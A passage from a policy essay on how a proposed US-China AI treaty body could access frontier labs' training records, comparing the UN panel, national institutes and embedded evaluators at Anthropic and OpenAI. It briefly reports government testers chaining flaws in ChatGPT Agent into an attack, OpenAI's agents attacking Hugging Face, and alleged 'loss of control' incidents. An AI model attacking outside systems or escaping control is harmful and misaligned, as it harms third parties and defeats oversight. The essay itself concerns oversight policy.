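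Panel members assess research but have no power to demand company records. Their co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said they had included only findings with a broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That rule is sound for a report that went to all 193 UN members, but it would work badly for estimating *g*, because published estimates differ by a factor of 30 and a treaty body would have to choose a number anyway.

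The *International AI Safety Report* does a similar job. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's other co-chair, leads it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. They review published work and do not recommend policies. The edition's estimated range for efficiency gains used data that ended in 2023, so it left out most of the recent progress in post-training. Bengio's team also issued two shorter updates in late 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

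National AI security institutes have closer access to the models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2025 its staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They at first judged the flaws useless to an attacker because of the product's security measures, but later combined them with another attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

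Tests like these can show a government what a model can do, but not how much compute the developer needed to train it. The agreements are also voluntary. The institutes belong to what OpenAI calls "allied governments", so they are poorly placed to judge Chinese models under a treaty with China.

Neither these bodies nor the EU's scientific panel can change a rule, but the panel can alert the Commission to a model that falls below the threshold.

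### Outsiders inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

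Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, and the terms it announced give it no veto over METR's findings.

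OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The table compares what these outside groups and the government advisers can see and publish.

| Who | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
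| UN panel and *International AI Safety Report* | Published research | Their full reports |
| US and UK institutes | New models, under voluntary agreements | Selected test results |
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions that METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for the biological and chemical chapter of one risk report | Findings that Anthropic approves |
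| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and pre-approved staff | Two reports, with redactions at OpenAI's request |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's tests of their alignment | Findings, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Critics soon compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

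Thezvi welcomed the four groups as credible and their work as valuable, but judged the access "nothing like employee level". He pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks, and Apollo's team has only four months. It would be unfair to judge the programme by its first weeks, but neither company has legally committed to continuing it.

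The exclusions would matter a great deal to a treaty body. METR's team at Anthropic can't see model architecture, and the transformer, one of the largest efficiency gains on record, was a new architecture. Evaluators working on these terms could miss the next such advance. At OpenAI, METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR's staff may learn a lot about how much compute such training now takes, but their task is to look for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions the developer did not intend.

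### Ties to companies and governments

Many of the people who understand frontier training well enough to judge it have worked for a developer or depend on one for access. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company, which is a sensible minimum. METR's *Featured Research* says METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it free access to models. METR could lose that access if it offended them. Its critical review in May is some evidence that this risk has not stopped it from publishing criticism.

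Other evaluators have closer ties to the companies they evaluate. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will directly fund its own evaluation by the consultancy Accenture, with which it also runs a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a company with which they have other significant business. Thezvi thought Goodfire's project looked much like contract work for OpenAI, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

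A treaty body could avoid most of this. The parties could pay its experts out of compulsory dues, forbid them to hold shares in AI companies, and require a waiting period between working for an AI company and serving on the body, in either order. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board already requires members to disclose conflicts. Strict rules would deter some of the best candidates, who can earn far more in industry, so the body would also need to offer good salaries.

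Money will not remove experts' ties to their governments, and an American or Chinese scientist who reports an unwelcome number may face consequences at home. The parties could have experts from both countries work from the same records and publish separate estimates when they disagree. If the Americans estimated a fourfold gain and the Chinese a sixfold gain, the parties would know roughly how far apart they were, and the limit could be based on the higher figure until the disagreement was resolved.

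A government can also stop a body from working by blocking appointments to it. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) heard appeals in trade disputes. WTO members appoint its judges by consensus, which allowed the United States to block appointments from 2017. Since December 2019, the body has lacked the three judges it needs to hear a case. The MIRI draft has the same weakness, because the United States and China must agree on the CTB's Director-General.

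One way to keep seats filled when a vote is blocked is to let members stay until they are replaced, as judges of the International Court of Justice do. Appointing members by majority vote also helps, as it did for the UN panel. The outvoted government can still ignore the experts, though, and an AI ban could not work without the United States.

### Secret evidence and public reasons

If a treaty body tells a government to stop its companies' training runs, the government will want to know why, and the reason may be a rival company's trade secret. Reuters reports that evaluators and companies already argue about this, because the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks.

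The OPCW handled a similar conflict after the Salisbury poisoning. It published a summary confirming the British findings, but gave the name and structure of the nerve agent only in a full report to member states. An AI body could likewise publish its estimate of *g* with a range and a description of its methods, and let security-cleared experts from each party examine the records. Governments that trust neither the body nor each other could then rely on their own experts.

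Anthropic's agreement with METR lets Anthropic redact certain details, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Apollo's terms with OpenAI include a similar rule for conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A similar right is worth giving to a treaty body, because it could at least stop a state from hiding evidence and then complaining that the experts had none.

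Changing the training limit can also reveal secrets, as a public list of banned research would. If the CTB suddenly cut the limit tenfold, every developer would learn that somebody had found a tenfold efficiency gain, and some would start looking for it. Governments had the same worry when they listed the Novichok agents.

The body could hide small gains by cutting the limit on a regular schedule, each time by slightly more than the evidence required. It could also publish only the methods it has approved, as the MIRI draft suggests for large runs, and keep its reasons for rejecting others secret. It could not disguise a sudden tenfold cut. But a developer who learned from the cut that a saving existed would still have to find it, which normally takes experiments, and the lower limit would make the large ones illegal. Keeping the old limit to protect the secret would be riskier, since the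 people who found the method could keep using it.

### Too few people

The UN panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical skill to assess the most capable AI models. Even specialists can run short of time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) described how two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had six days on site and so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

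METR's larger team at Anthropic faces the same problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic had compared its evaluators with bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of experience. He sells security services, but his point about workload is hard to dispute, since six people with employee-level access also receive as many documents as employees do.

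A treaty body's job would be narrower than auditing everything a company does. Its efficiency team would need the compute and test results of perhaps a few dozen important runs a year, plus the experiments behind them. A ban would also put some of the companies' best researchers out of their old jobs, and the body could hire them. Their ties to those companies are the kind that conflict-of-interest rules are meant to exclude, so the parties would have to relax the rules for some staff and keep them away from their former employers' records.

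Using AI to read the records would let a small staff cover more of them, but researchers would have to check its work closely. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A body meant to restrain AI would also have trouble explaining to a sceptical government why an AI had done most of the reading.

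### Advice that arrives late

Even a good review can be out of date when it appears. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* limits its conclusions in a footnote to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so they did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had. The UN panel's second report will come about ten months after its first. In that time, a fixed compute limit would become 2.5 times looser at a threefold yearly gain and 4.5 times looser at a sixfold gain.

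Much of this delay comes from writing long reports and agreeing on their wording. A treaty body could issue a short estimate every three months, with a range and no requirement for consensus, and leave the full explanation to a yearly report. Three months of progress would loosen the limit by about a third if the yearly gain is threefold, and by just over half if it is sixfold. The experts would need continuous access to work at that pace, because a team that negotiates its scope for each project, as the evaluators at OpenAI do, would spend much of the quarter negotiating.

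Speed would make mistakes more likely. The body might cut the limit because of a result that later turned out to be a quirk of one benchmark. Publishing a range would help governments see how certain each estimate was. They could correct a mistaken cut the next quarter with fairly little harm, though companies that had cancelled a training run in the meantime would probably consider the harm greater.

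### What access would a treaty have to grant?

The body's most valuable power would be the right to see training records, including the compute used in each run, the methods, and the experiments that compared those methods. Without it, the experts would depend on what companies chose to disclose. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested that claim.

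The EU's AI Act provides a legal precedent for such access. Under it, the Commission can demand documents from a model's provider, evaluate the model, using its source code if necessary, and fine a provider that refuses. But the Commission regulates companies in its own market, while a treaty would let American and Chinese inspectors read each other's most valuable commercial secrets. Both governments would probably object to this more than to anything else in the treaty. To limit what is disclosed, inspectors could read the records on site without copying them, or the parties could agree on software that calculates the compute saving from the records and releases only the result. Both sides would have to trust the software, so engineers from both countries would have to examine it.

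The body would also need to test models before release. The CTB would have this power over monitored training runs, and companies have already voluntarily accepted such testing by the national institutes. Military models would be harder to test because the results could show a rival what they can attack. The CWC lets a state protect unrelated secrets during some inspections by covering displays or shutting down computers. That works when inspectors are sampling chemicals, but at an AI laboratory they would need to examine the computers themselves.

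Private interviews with staff would be the easiest way to learn what the records leave out. METR proposed in October that developers allow them. Thezvi quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety project. All three thought the new terms made it easy for the company to hide things. A treaty could forbid punishing employees who speak to inspectors, but an authoritarian government could easily ignore that ban, and any government would worry that the interviews were a cover for recruiting spies.

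Finally, the experts would need their own computers. To measure how much compute a method saves, they would have to train models with and without it. Some savings appear only at large scale, so small tests would not be enough. The body would therefore be doing research on how to train AI more efficiently, which the MIRI draft would restrict, and a leak would spread the results. The parties could limit this risk by keeping the work at one guarded site controlled by both powers.

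Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the group's agreement with OpenAI, warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Powers that governments are too cautious to use may also achieve little. Under the CWC, any party can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another's territory, but no government has done so, even after the Salisbury poisoning. Requesting one amounts to a public accusation. An AI body with routine access to every declared run could collect most of its evidence without any government having to accuse another.
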